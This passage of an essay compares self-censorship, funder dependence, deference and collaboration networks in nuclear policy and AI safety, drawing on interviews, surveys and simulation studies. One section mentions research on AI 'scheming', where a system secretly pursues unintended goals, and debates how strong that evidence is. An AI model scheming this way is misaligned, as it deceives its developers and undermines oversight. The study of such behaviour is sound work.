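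Interested parties were involved in the AI studies too. FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, was one of McLean's interviewees and commented on drafts. AE Studio works on alignment approaches that it considers neglected, and its survey found that researchers thought the field had left plausible approaches unexplored. That finding may be right, but it also supports the company's case for its own work.

The researchers who questioned people working on nuclear risk all collected their answers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. AI safety has changed even faster. According to Transformer, applications to one well-known training programme for alignment researchers rose roughly twentyfold in three years, so many people now in the field joined after McLean and AE Studio asked their questions.

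### What nuclear professionals keep to themselves

N Square grouped its informants by years of experience: up to seven, eight to fifteen, and more than fifteen. Many in the youngest group thought open criticism would endanger their jobs and reputations. One woman said she would be working at McDonald's if the transcript of her interview appeared under her name. One man said at least 300 people would apply for his job if he lost it, and that colleagues could gradually freeze a person out.

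The most senior people mostly said they had nothing to hide. Several had already said everything in public. One said that her reputation protected her, and that her spouse earned enough for her to leave the field if she were fired.

Informants held back some criticisms and ideas. Some would not tell funders about problems in their own organisations because they expected to lose grants. Others would not accuse a respected figure of misconduct, or say openly that the field discriminated against women. Several women kept unusual ideas to themselves because they thought a single mistake would mark them as ridiculous. Informants felt pressure from critics of the status quo as well as from its defenders. One woman saw a risk in challenging what she called an emerging orthodoxy on the left, and another said that trying to understand the middle ground made a person seem less credible.

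Much of this silence concerned the workplace rather than nuclear strategy, and people in a field could treat interns badly and still examine treaties carefully. But some informants connected the two. One woman feared for her career because she had said the field was unwilling to consider challenges to the status quo.

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, told Hurlburt and colleagues that a newcomer to nuclear policy had to master the technical details and the accepted theory before she could have an opinion. Flournoy thought that women learn to solve problems partly by re-examining basic assumptions, and said that this was unwelcome in discussions of nuclear policy. She compared it to wearing a "consensual straitjacket". Another interviewee thought a person needed 20 or 25 years of experience before she could even raise her hand.

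The women used the phrase about officials who plan nuclear forces and deterrence, a group some of them called the priesthood. They found the offices that worked on arms control and non-proliferation more open to new people and ideas. Their description of a straitjacket is therefore better evidence about the people disarmament campaigners argue with than about the campaigners or the arms controllers.

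N Square's informants worked on arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament, and many were miserable. Both accounts could be accurate, because the women in the New America study were comparing arms control with work on nuclear forces and deterrence, while at least one of N Square's informants was comparing it with other fields, which she had found much kinder to young people. The 23 women in the New America study had also succeeded in their careers, and many said they had become more willing to speak as they advanced.

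The Ploughshares Fund survey shows that the complaints extend beyond these two groups. Two-thirds of respondents named shrinking funding as a critical problem. Between 35 and 40 percent named each of three others: competition between isolated organisations, the lack of a mass constituency, and a field stuck in old ideas and averse to risk. Forty-six percent of women named the last of these, compared with 21 percent of men. If everyone answered the question, that is about 45 women and 12 men.

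These figures cannot be used to estimate how common such views are, because anyone in the field could respond and the sample was not representative. Some subgroups were also tiny. Only 14 percent of respondents from Europe and Asia, or about three people, complained of fragmentation, compared with 37 percent of those from American organisations.

### What AI safety researchers keep to themselves

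McLean's interviewees were more outspoken. When he asked them about the AI safety community's big mistakes, many criticised well-known colleagues and organisations on the record. Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had kept too many results secret. Richard Ngo argued that the movement was too eager to gain money and influence, and that this had made outsiders distrust it. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it too insular.

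McLean's findings don't establish that AI safety tolerates criticism better than nuclear policy does, because McLean chose people partly for their seniority, and senior people in nuclear policy also said they spoke freely. A fair comparison would need interviews with AI safety researchers in their first years of work, who have fewer savings and no reputation to protect them.

Employees of AI companies describe a more formal restraint. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers therefore avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish. He also thought that claims about AI's benefits got through review much more easily than claims about its dangers. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional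 retaliation. Some of McLean's interviewees pointed out that contracts can limit what people say about a company even after they leave it.

Others worry about looking strange. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant in an earlier survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving his real estimates of the danger. He had put 65 percent on outcomes where he expected respected effective altruists to say 10 percent, and he did not want to make himself or the community seem weird. He gave his real figures anyway, in a survey he remembered as anonymous. A more cautious person might have given figures closer to 10 percent, which would have lowered the published average and made the next person with a high estimate more uneasy about reporting it.

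Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported direct pressure over *Democratising Risk* (2021), their critique of how scholars study threats to humanity's survival. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it, and that these disputes were partly about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Readers who have not seen the advice against publishing cannot tell whether the people who gave it thought the paper was dangerous or just weak. Cremer and Kemp did publish the paper, and members of the movement discussed the complaint at length on the forum.

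### What members wrongly believe about one another

AE Studio looked for hidden disagreement by asking respondents how far they agreed with each statement, then asking them to predict how their community would answer. If people often conceal a view, their colleagues should underestimate how many hold it. Social psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most others hold another.

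Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers misjudged one another's views in several ways. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They tended to think that work on making AI more capable was compatible with work on making it safe, but predicted that others would disagree. They were also more hopeful about making real progress in time than they expected their colleagues to be.

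Researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues favoured. A likely explanation is that they read one another's papers but have to guess how worried others are. If the most pessimistic people write the most about timelines and catastrophe, readers may mistake them for the majority.

The effective altruists seemed to make a larger mistake. They rated how promising work on AI risk was at 3.84 on average on a five-point scale, but predicted that the average would be 4.43. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, while respondents predicted that more than 40 percent would. The researchers noticed that the predictions matched large funders' spending better than the respondents' own views did. Members may have been inferring each other's beliefs from what the biggest foundation funded.

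An unrepresentative sample could produce the same result. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio recruited people through posts on two forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. One commenter cited data from 2020 in which the most involved effective altruists did prioritize long-term causes. AE Studio replied that nearly all its respondents were highly involved, and that the community's predictions were closer to the 2020 data. The second point supports the commenter equally well, because the respondents may have described their community correctly without being typical of it.

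The same doubt is weaker for alignment researchers, since about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and 18 percent led or helped to lead an organisation. If their errors were real, some people in AI safety may be conforming to opinions that few hold. A regular anonymous poll could correct this without anyone having to dissent openly.

### Dependence on a few funders

People in both fields say relying on a small number of donors makes them careful. One of N Square's informants said he would keep quiet if he depended entirely on the three biggest nuclear funders. Others complained that funders ask organisations to cooperate but make them compete for small grants, so they guard their ideas from one another. When Ploughshares Fund asked what funders should do besides finding more money, the most common answer was to reward collaboration instead of penalising it.

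Funding has since shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations in the field, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear policy work. The Hewlett Foundation also left, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes both departures to a lack of measurable progress. If foundations leave when they see no progress, organisations have a strong reason not to admit that their plans are failing. N Square's informants also said that the field had no agreed way to measure success, which makes it easy to avoid admitting failure.

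The best evidence beyond grant recipients' complaints comes from Egeland and Pelopidas, who read the donor lists of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks. They concluded that effectively all of them took money from companies that help make nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They report that 58 percent listed such companies, 91 percent listed such governments, and 56 percent listed both, which means about 93 percent listed at least one. The donations do not show that any think tank changed what it wrote.

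They therefore interviewed nine analysts and four grant managers. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and three of the managers said that money could discourage criticism. One, who worked for a weapons company, hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. A former official in the foreign ministry of a country under American nuclear protection said that the ministry deterred criticism mainly through its ability to refuse future grants. The managers had no obvious reason to invent an admission that made their employers look bad.

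Direct censorship was rarer. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and cited pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed after a government withdrew its funding. Egeland and Pelopidas think that funders have the most influence when they choose whom to support. An analyst may sincerely believe what she writes about the value of deterrence, and hold her job because she believes it. She then has nothing to censor, so a promise of academic freedom would not make her work more critical.

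The sample was small, and the researchers chose it to find out how influence works, not how common it is. They also left out donors who want disarmament. N Square partly fills that gap, because its informants depended on foundations that want to reduce nuclear danger, and some were wary of those foundations too. Egeland and Pelopidas say in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* that their own programme refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, so they are hardly neutral on whether others should accept it.

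AI safety relies even more visibly on one funder. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when Joe Carlsmith worked there, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It also helps fund programmes that train new researchers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

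Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, published a long criticism of the field that the foundation supports, so the foundation evidently tolerates some criticism. But outsiders cannot know which articles the editors never commissioned. The grant figures show that AI safety researchers depend on few donors, but no study has yet interviewed grantmakers about what they would refuse to fund. The evidence about nuclear think tanks is much stronger on this point.

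### Friends who are also colleagues

People complain about close personal ties mainly in AI safety. Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some live only with other members of the community. A researcher who critically reviews a company's safety plan may therefore be judging a housemate's work. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too close to the companies, and five thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had probably been bad.

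Career histories confirm part of this. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from the companies that build them and from organisations tied to effective altruism. Such moves are common in a small specialty because few employers need the skill. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the conflicts in good faith. Co-authorship records offer a broader test, but they belong to network research.

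*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, gives a reason to worry about the results of such closeness. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who had grown fond of their animals reported that the apes could form sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, reviewed his videotapes and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly copied his teachers' signs.

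Summerfield and his colleagues see similar risks in the study of scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that a small set of overlapping authors from "a tight-knit community" produced most of the claims, and that worried people may read too much into alarming behaviour. Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that they want more careful claims because they take the risks seriously. A defender of the original studies could reply that overlapping authorship does not make an experiment wrong. AI systems might scheme even if the early evidence for it was weak, and only better experiments can settle that. Insiders can also correct their own mistakes, as Terrace did in his ape research.

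People in nuclear policy reported almost the opposite problem. N Square's informants complained of rivalry, cruelty and the lack of any community that could sustain them. Early-career staff felt that their peers supported them but their elders often did not. Informants also described a "clubby" field that people enter through contacts and unpaid internships, and one said that many still felt beholden to certain figures, but they complained far less about these things.

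N Square's younger informants worked in a field full of rivals, yet they said they did not dare to speak freely. Their silence came from hierarchy and insecure jobs. This counts somewhat against the view that cohesion suppresses criticism, because if friendship were the main cause of silence, people in such a field should speak more freely. However, N Square did not measure cohesion, and nobody has asked junior people in the two fields the same questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

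### Deference to prominent figures

Informants in both fields say a few people have too much influence, but they describe it differently. Four of the 17 people who spoke to McLean thought many in AI safety do not think enough for themselves. They named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as people whose views others adopt too readily. Alex Turner called this hero worship. Jamie Bernardi added that AI safety had become a major influence on policy, so governments might now be relying on the judgement of a handful of people.

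In nuclear policy, interviewees talked more about rank than admiration. The women in the New America study mentioned "graybeards" and "silverbacks", and described a canon of Cold War theory that newcomers had to learn before anyone would listen to them. Some of N Square's younger interviewees thought senior figures clung to old strategies to protect their importance, while several senior people thought the young complained too much and chased novelty.

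The difference affects which remedies would help. A junior nuclear analyst who stays quiet in front of a silverback might express her doubt in an anonymous review. Anonymity would do little to draw out dissent from an AI safety researcher who has sincerely adopted an admired person's view, or from officials like those in Janis's cases who agreed with their group.

There is little evidence beyond testimony in either case. McLean's own results count against the strongest version of the complaint. Seven interviewees largely accepted the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, but two explicitly rejected it, and others were more concerned about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. McLean sought people with diverse opinions, so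 these numbers do not describe the whole field, but they show that some senior people disagree with its most famous writers and still have successful careers there.

A better test would track opinions over time. If a prominent researcher halved his estimate of the danger without giving a new argument, independent thinkers would have little reason to change theirs. A similar drop in his readers' estimates would be good evidence of deference.

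### Urgency

AI safety researchers often say they avoid slow forms of scrutiny because they lack time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described how someone who expects transformative AI within two years might feel about writing papers at all: "We can't be standing around writing."

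Publishing habits provide some independent evidence. Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, without sending it to a journal. In Navaie's small pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent test of its central claim. But urgency is only one possible cause. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers before review, including many who do not fear catastrophe. When David Krueger, a professor of AI, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they gave other reasons as well. Some did not know how to write such papers, and some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

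AE Studio's results suggest that some of the hurry may come from researchers misjudging what their colleagues believe. If most researchers in 2024 did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought that their colleagues did, a researcher could skip a slow review to meet a deadline that few of her colleagues believed in. The majority might still have been wrong to expect human-level AI to take longer than five years.

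Nuclear professionals also live with the thought of catastrophe, but they complained that their field moves too slowly. Some said colleagues had done the same thing for 30 years. N Square argued that the field would not reach its goals unless it dealt with unfairness at work, in answer to people who might ask why anyone should spend time on this when a nuclear war could come at any moment.

Fiona Hovenden, a researcher with training in psychotherapy who helped N Square design the interviews, offered another explanation. She suggested that people cope with constant dread by treating nuclear war as a purely technical subject, and then shun colleagues who remind them of the human reality. If so, fear could make a group less willing to listen even when nobody is in a hurry. She presented this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that some people would consider it irrelevant. The interviews cannot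 confirm it, because people who cope this way would be unaware that they were doing so.

### What close ties make easier

People who know one another can exchange information quickly. Alex Altair, an independent alignment researcher, told Transformer that when recruiting, he can message someone he already knows and rely on past experience, but he has to investigate a stranger. Criticism can benefit from the same trust. A researcher can show a friend an unfinished argument and learn within a day that it fails, while a journal might take months to find a reviewer who understands it less well. Transformer criticizes the field's insularity, but also says the field's forums host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

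Allies can also help an unpopular idea survive. When someone in the American government proposed destroying Syria's chemical weapons at sea, Pentagon colleagues dismissed the idea because the United States had never tried it. According to several of the women Hurlburt and her colleagues interviewed, one woman kept arguing for it, and a small group of well-placed female colleagues supported her. In August 2014 the Defense Department announced that the crew of an American ship had finished the work several weeks early. The women may remember their part as larger than it was, though they were modest about it and said a man had the idea first. The public record confirms that the plan worked, but not that it was adopted because of their support.

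People who publish lists of their own community's mistakes deserve credit for doing so, and McLean's interviewees could have given him bland answers. Some of their complaints concerned faults the field had begun to correct. Those who objected to excessive theory were mostly talking about earlier research and thought researchers now did more experiments. Several regretted that the movement had neglected public policy, where many of its members now work.

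Criticism may not have caused these changes. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical research on the grounds that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to test. Once such models appeared, researchers could have turned to experiments even if nobody had complained. The week Transformer's article came out, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This shows that a fashionable research area can lose support in AI safety, but it doesn't show that critics like Hendrycks persuaded anyone.

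### The people whom interviewers miss

People who have left a field are hard to find, and those who are afraid to speak may refuse an interview. N Square spoke to people who still worked in Washington. One of them knew many who had left, including at least four who had called the field toxic, but the study did not include those people. The women in the New America report had stayed in the field for decades. AE Studio recruited on forums, so anyone who had stopped reading them in disgust would probably have missed the invitation. Everyone McLean approached already accepted, to some degree, that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Egeland and Pelopidas did better in this respect by including former think tank employees, some of whom had resigned.

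Other features of the studies make grievances look more common. Unhappy people may be more willing to be interviewed. Egeland and Pelopidas invited interviewees to suggest others, and people tend to know colleagues who share their frustrations. McLean's question about big mistakes invited criticism. N Square organised its material with a formula from management theory, D × V × F > R, which means that change happens when the product of dissatisfaction (D), a vision of the future (V) and feasible first steps (F) exceeds resistance (R). If dissatisfaction is zero, so is the product, so analysts who use this formula need to find dissatisfaction to make a case for change.

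These biases can cancel each other out. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a field have serious doubts about its strategy, and 20 of the doubters leave. An interviewer who reached everyone still there would find 10 doubters among 80 people, or about 13 percent. If all 10 doubters agreed to talk but only a third of the other 70 did, she would interview about 33 people and find doubts in 30 percent of them, which happens to match the share in the field before anyone left.

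Researchers could avoid much of this by starting with a list of everyone who joined certain organisations in a given year and interviewing them all again five years later, wherever they worked by then. They could also ask each person for one criticism they had made and one they had withheld, so that both contented and unhappy people would have something to report.

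## Networks of collaboration and what they do to shared judgement

If most members of a field took their view from the same few papers or people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even in a survey that reached everyone and got honest answers. Statisticians can work out how much weaker, and philosophers and psychologists have studied what happens when people exchange results or opinions. Researchers have also begun to map who works with whom on the dangers of AI.

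### How many opinions a group really has

Suppose 100 people estimate the year some technology will arrive. If their errors are unrelated, the guesses that are too early and those that are too late largely cancel out, and the average is much more accurate than a typical guess. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

The average correlation between people's errors, r, measures how far they make the same mistakes. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If n people are equally accurate, their average opinion is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

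n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This follows from splitting each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is hers alone. Suppose each person's error has a variance (average squared size) of 1, with r coming from the shared part and 1 − r from the individual part. Averaging n people's judgements leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the individual variance by n, so the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The average of m independent people's judgements has a variance of 1/m, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

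| Number of people | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between members' errors, which they would probably never notice, makes the combined judgement of 100 people only about as accurate as that of 17 independent people. At 0.3 the equivalent number is about 3, and recruiting 900 more people hardly raises it, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Four equally accurate people with independent errors would do better than all 1,000. Someone who tends to err in the opposite direction is even more useful. Two people whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are together as accurate as four independent people.

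### Why people share errors

Deference can raise r very quickly. Suppose that 59 of 100 researchers copy an admired colleague's estimate, and the other 40 work out their own. The average of all 100 is then worth fewer than three independent opinions. If only 19 had copied her and the other 80 had worked out their own, it would be worth about 21. An observer who knew who had copied whom could do much better by counting the 60 identical estimates as one, leaving 41 independent opinions. Asking people where they got their view may therefore be more useful than asking more people.

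Shared reading has a similar effect, since people who learned a subject from the same few books tend to overlook what those books left out. Funders can produce shared errors without changing anyone's mind, if they support people who already see the problem as they do. Egeland and Pelopidas suspected that donors to nuclear think tanks had this effect.

A shared influence can also make everyone more accurate. Students who use a sound textbook make fewer mistakes than students without one, but the mistakes they still make are more often the same ones. A high r therefore makes the number of people who agree weaker evidence that they are right, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

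Nobody can calculate r, the correlation between people's errors, for beliefs about nuclear war or AI catastrophe without knowing the right answers. Agreement alone doesn't show that people share errors, because people who are all correct also agree. Researchers could estimate r from questions that events have since settled, but people who make different mistakes about next year may still make the same mistakes about the next twenty years.

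### Exchanging opinions

Francis Galton collected 784 farmers' independent guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their median was more accurate than the individual guesses, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. In later experiments, people could revise their estimates after learning what others had said.

Jan Lorenz and his co-authors found in 2011 that social influence narrowed the range of opinions without making them more accurate. People usually move towards the more common answers. A group that starts biased can therefore converge on a wrong answer, and its members may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

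Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result in 2017 with decentralised networks, in which everyone has the same number of contacts. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes experiments of this kind, in which social influence improved both individual estimates and the group's average. Centralised networks, where a few people have far more contacts than the rest, gave markedly different results.

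It is odd that the average improved, because if everyone had the same number of contacts and gave each contact's opinion the same weight, all the first estimates would count equally and the average would not change. The average can improve if people who start closer to the truth revise their estimates less than others do. In a centralised network, the estimate of a person with many contacts counts many times over, regardless of how much she knows.

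Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why studies of social influence disagree. They concluded that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are spread. Suppose five people guess 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300, which gives an average of 100. The person who guessed 300 then sees the other guesses and drops to 100, which lowers the average to 60. This makes the group's average more accurate if the right answer is 60, but less accurate if it is 100.

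Estimates of the danger from AI may well be spread like this, with many low figures and a few close to certainty. The survey participant who felt uneasy about writing 65 percent, when he expected respected colleagues to write 10, was like the person who guessed 300. If people like him lower their figures to fit in, the group will look more united, but nobody yet knows whether its average will be more accurate.

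### Exchanging results

Scientists also exchange evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) how sharing more of it can do harm, even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly.

In his example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment she prefers, so only two of them test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get disappointing results. Each researcher had a 40 percent chance of getting such results if the new treatment was better, and a 60 percent chance if it was worse.

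If all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. They all then prefer the old treatment, and because testing it gives them no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. Two such results will occur together 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56 percent, so she would have run another test and might have found the truth.

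Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. But the study had used a stain that does not show the bacterium responsible well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements, running each 10,000 times. In the first, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In the second, one member of the ring was also connected to everyone. In the third, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but when the fully connected group succeeded, it did so much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to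 six people and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability.

A sparse network is more reliable because unlucky results reach fewer people. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network of that size. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, so it takes longer to succeed.

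In these simulations, a group's performance depended on its total number of links, and it did not suffer when some members had more contacts than others. This seems to conflict with the estimation experiments, where central figures did make a difference. A likely explanation is that Zollman's simulated researchers share data and draw their own conclusions, while people in the estimation experiments see only one another's conclusions. If so, a famous scientist may do less damage to a group's judgement by publishing her measurements than by publishing her opinion.

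### When it helps to share less

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of a sparse network usually disappeared. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent, which made them extremely hard to tell apart. When Rosenstock and her colleagues raised the second figure to 51 percent, the ring's advantage in groups of six shrank to about two percentage points. At 53 percent the advantage was gone, and the ring was only slower. The advantage was largest when groups were small and each researcher collected little data at a time.

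Rosenstock and colleagues warn that a real community can rarely tell whether its work is hard enough for sharing less to help. People who study catastrophic risk could argue that theirs is, since they are few, their data are poor and rival approaches are difficult to compare. But Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that any community has better ways to improve its chances than cutting communication.

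The models also assume that each trial gives noisy but unbiased evidence about which option is better. This assumption is reasonable for a technique meant to detect deception in an AI system, because researchers can try the technique many times, but it poorly describes a strategy for preventing an event that has never happened.

If the trade-off does apply, the right choice depends on how much time is left before AI becomes dangerous. A researcher who expects this within two years has a reason to share everything at once, while one who expects it in twenty has more reason to let rival teams work separately for a while. People who disagree about the timing may therefore also reasonably disagree about how closely their field should work together.

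Rosenstock and her colleagues accept Zollman's broader finding that a group benefits if its members pursue different ideas for some time before they settle on one. People may keep pursuing an unpopular idea because they are stubborn or because they do not know about others' results. Zollman found in 2010 that when both conditions hold, a group may never settle, since its members hold extreme views and seldom see the results that would change them. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), he found that bringing people with different opinions together can help them to agree and to find the truth, but does not always do so.

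A group can also lose variety because its members copy whatever seems to work. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists gathered data, built theories and borrowed parts of one another's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could check it against the whole simulated world. The scientists overrated their theories whatever they did, and did so more when they preferred to copy the ones that looked most successful. They got rid of bad theories efficiently but did not find better ones. The problem grew worse as the simulated world became more complex.

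Louis and Dubova deliberately gave these scientists no friends, funders or reputations, so their result suggests that a field can narrow too early even if nobody feels pressure to conform. It does not show how often this happens in real fields, where some people are contrary by temperament and others want credit for an original idea.

### Safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both think AI can do serious harm, but they do not think of themselves as one community. This makes them a useful test of two ideas about criticism. If closeness is what suppresses criticism, the two groups should criticise each other freely, and if a common cause is enough to make criticism useful, they should also learn from that criticism.

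AI safety and AI ethics researchers do criticise each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two standing complaints. One is that worry about unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The other, from an engineering perspective, is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system.

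The first complaint is partly a factual claim, which researchers could test by checking whether funding for work on present harms falls when interest in catastrophe rises. It is also a dispute over goals, because two sides that agree on the facts may still disagree about which harm to address with the next dollar.

The two groups may continue to disagree even if they talk. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen scientists choosing between two theories of combustion. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the newer one that they take up oxygen. Half the scientists measured the gas that went in, and the other half measured changes in mass, which gave strong evidence for oxygen.

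When the simulated scientists told one another only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the two halves of the group ended up supporting different theories. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to support oxygen. By analogy, an ethics researcher who audits hiring software and a safety researcher who tests an advanced model for deception see different evidence. They could read each other's findings for years and still disagree about which danger is greater, unless each also explained how much the evidence had changed her view and why. But the simulated scientists had a right answer to find, and a dispute about which harms matter most may not have one.

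### What the co-authorship figures measure

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the distance between the two communities. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and picked out those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords in all their papers.

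Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties stay within one field. This share is their measure of homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. If authors in two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

The 83 percent figure is less solid than it looks, because the calculation seems to allow for only two kinds of author, safety and ethics. The network consists of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them were mixed, belonging to neither side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties stayed within safety and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties stayed within ethics. If all the remaining ties ran between the two fields, there were about 2.8 ties inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics for each tie between them. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or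 83 percent, inside a field and leaves none for mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left out the mixed authors or classed each one as safety or ethics. They probably classed them, because leaving them out would have removed every tie between the two fields. Under their definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, since the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed.

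There is also a circularity, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. Co-authors will therefore often get the same label, however willing researchers are to work across the two fields. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not remove the problem.

The keywords are another weakness. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "transparency". A paper on helping a system handle unfamiliar images could count as safety even if its authors had never considered human extinction. The data also leave out preprints and forum posts, where many of the people most worried about catastrophe publish. The study is therefore better evidence about conference papers on two broad topics than about the communities that argue publicly.

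Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, and the version they published in July 2026 repeats it. In the detailed results, however, the matching figure is for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear in 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most chains pass through a few prolific people whichever authors count as safety or ethics, so this is very weak evidence of a divide.

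A third measure supports a modest gap between the fields. In the co-authorship network, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics colleague. The two fields seem somewhat separate, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is too strong for these numbers.

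### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers, with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from earlier research on AI safety, 35 organisations and a number of individual authors. The safety sample represents that community better than conference keywords do because it includes preprints, though it also leaves out blog posts. One of the two researchers sorted the papers by risk and remedy, based on their titles and abstracts.

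Ethics papers concentrated on discrimination and other harms to people, while safety papers dealt more with technical failures and with what future systems might be able to do. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did. Only safety researchers monitored the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

The two fields also shared several problems, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and AI systems that nobody can explain, but their researchers often had different reasons for wanting to solve them. Ethics researchers mainly wanted explanations so that someone could be held to account when a system failed, while safety researchers wanted explanations to help prevent the failure.

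The language of safety and ethics papers grew more alike over the years, and safety papers moved towards ethics papers more than the reverse. Criticism may have persuaded safety researchers, which would be encouraging, but the trend could also have arisen because both fields now study the same chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers may sound more alike because they use AI tools to write.

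Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the two communities can deal with each other, and they prefer the last. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the dispute and often call this neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides attend the same conferences but sit on separate panels and divide up the work. In critical bridging, they say exactly where they disagree and work together on shared problems.

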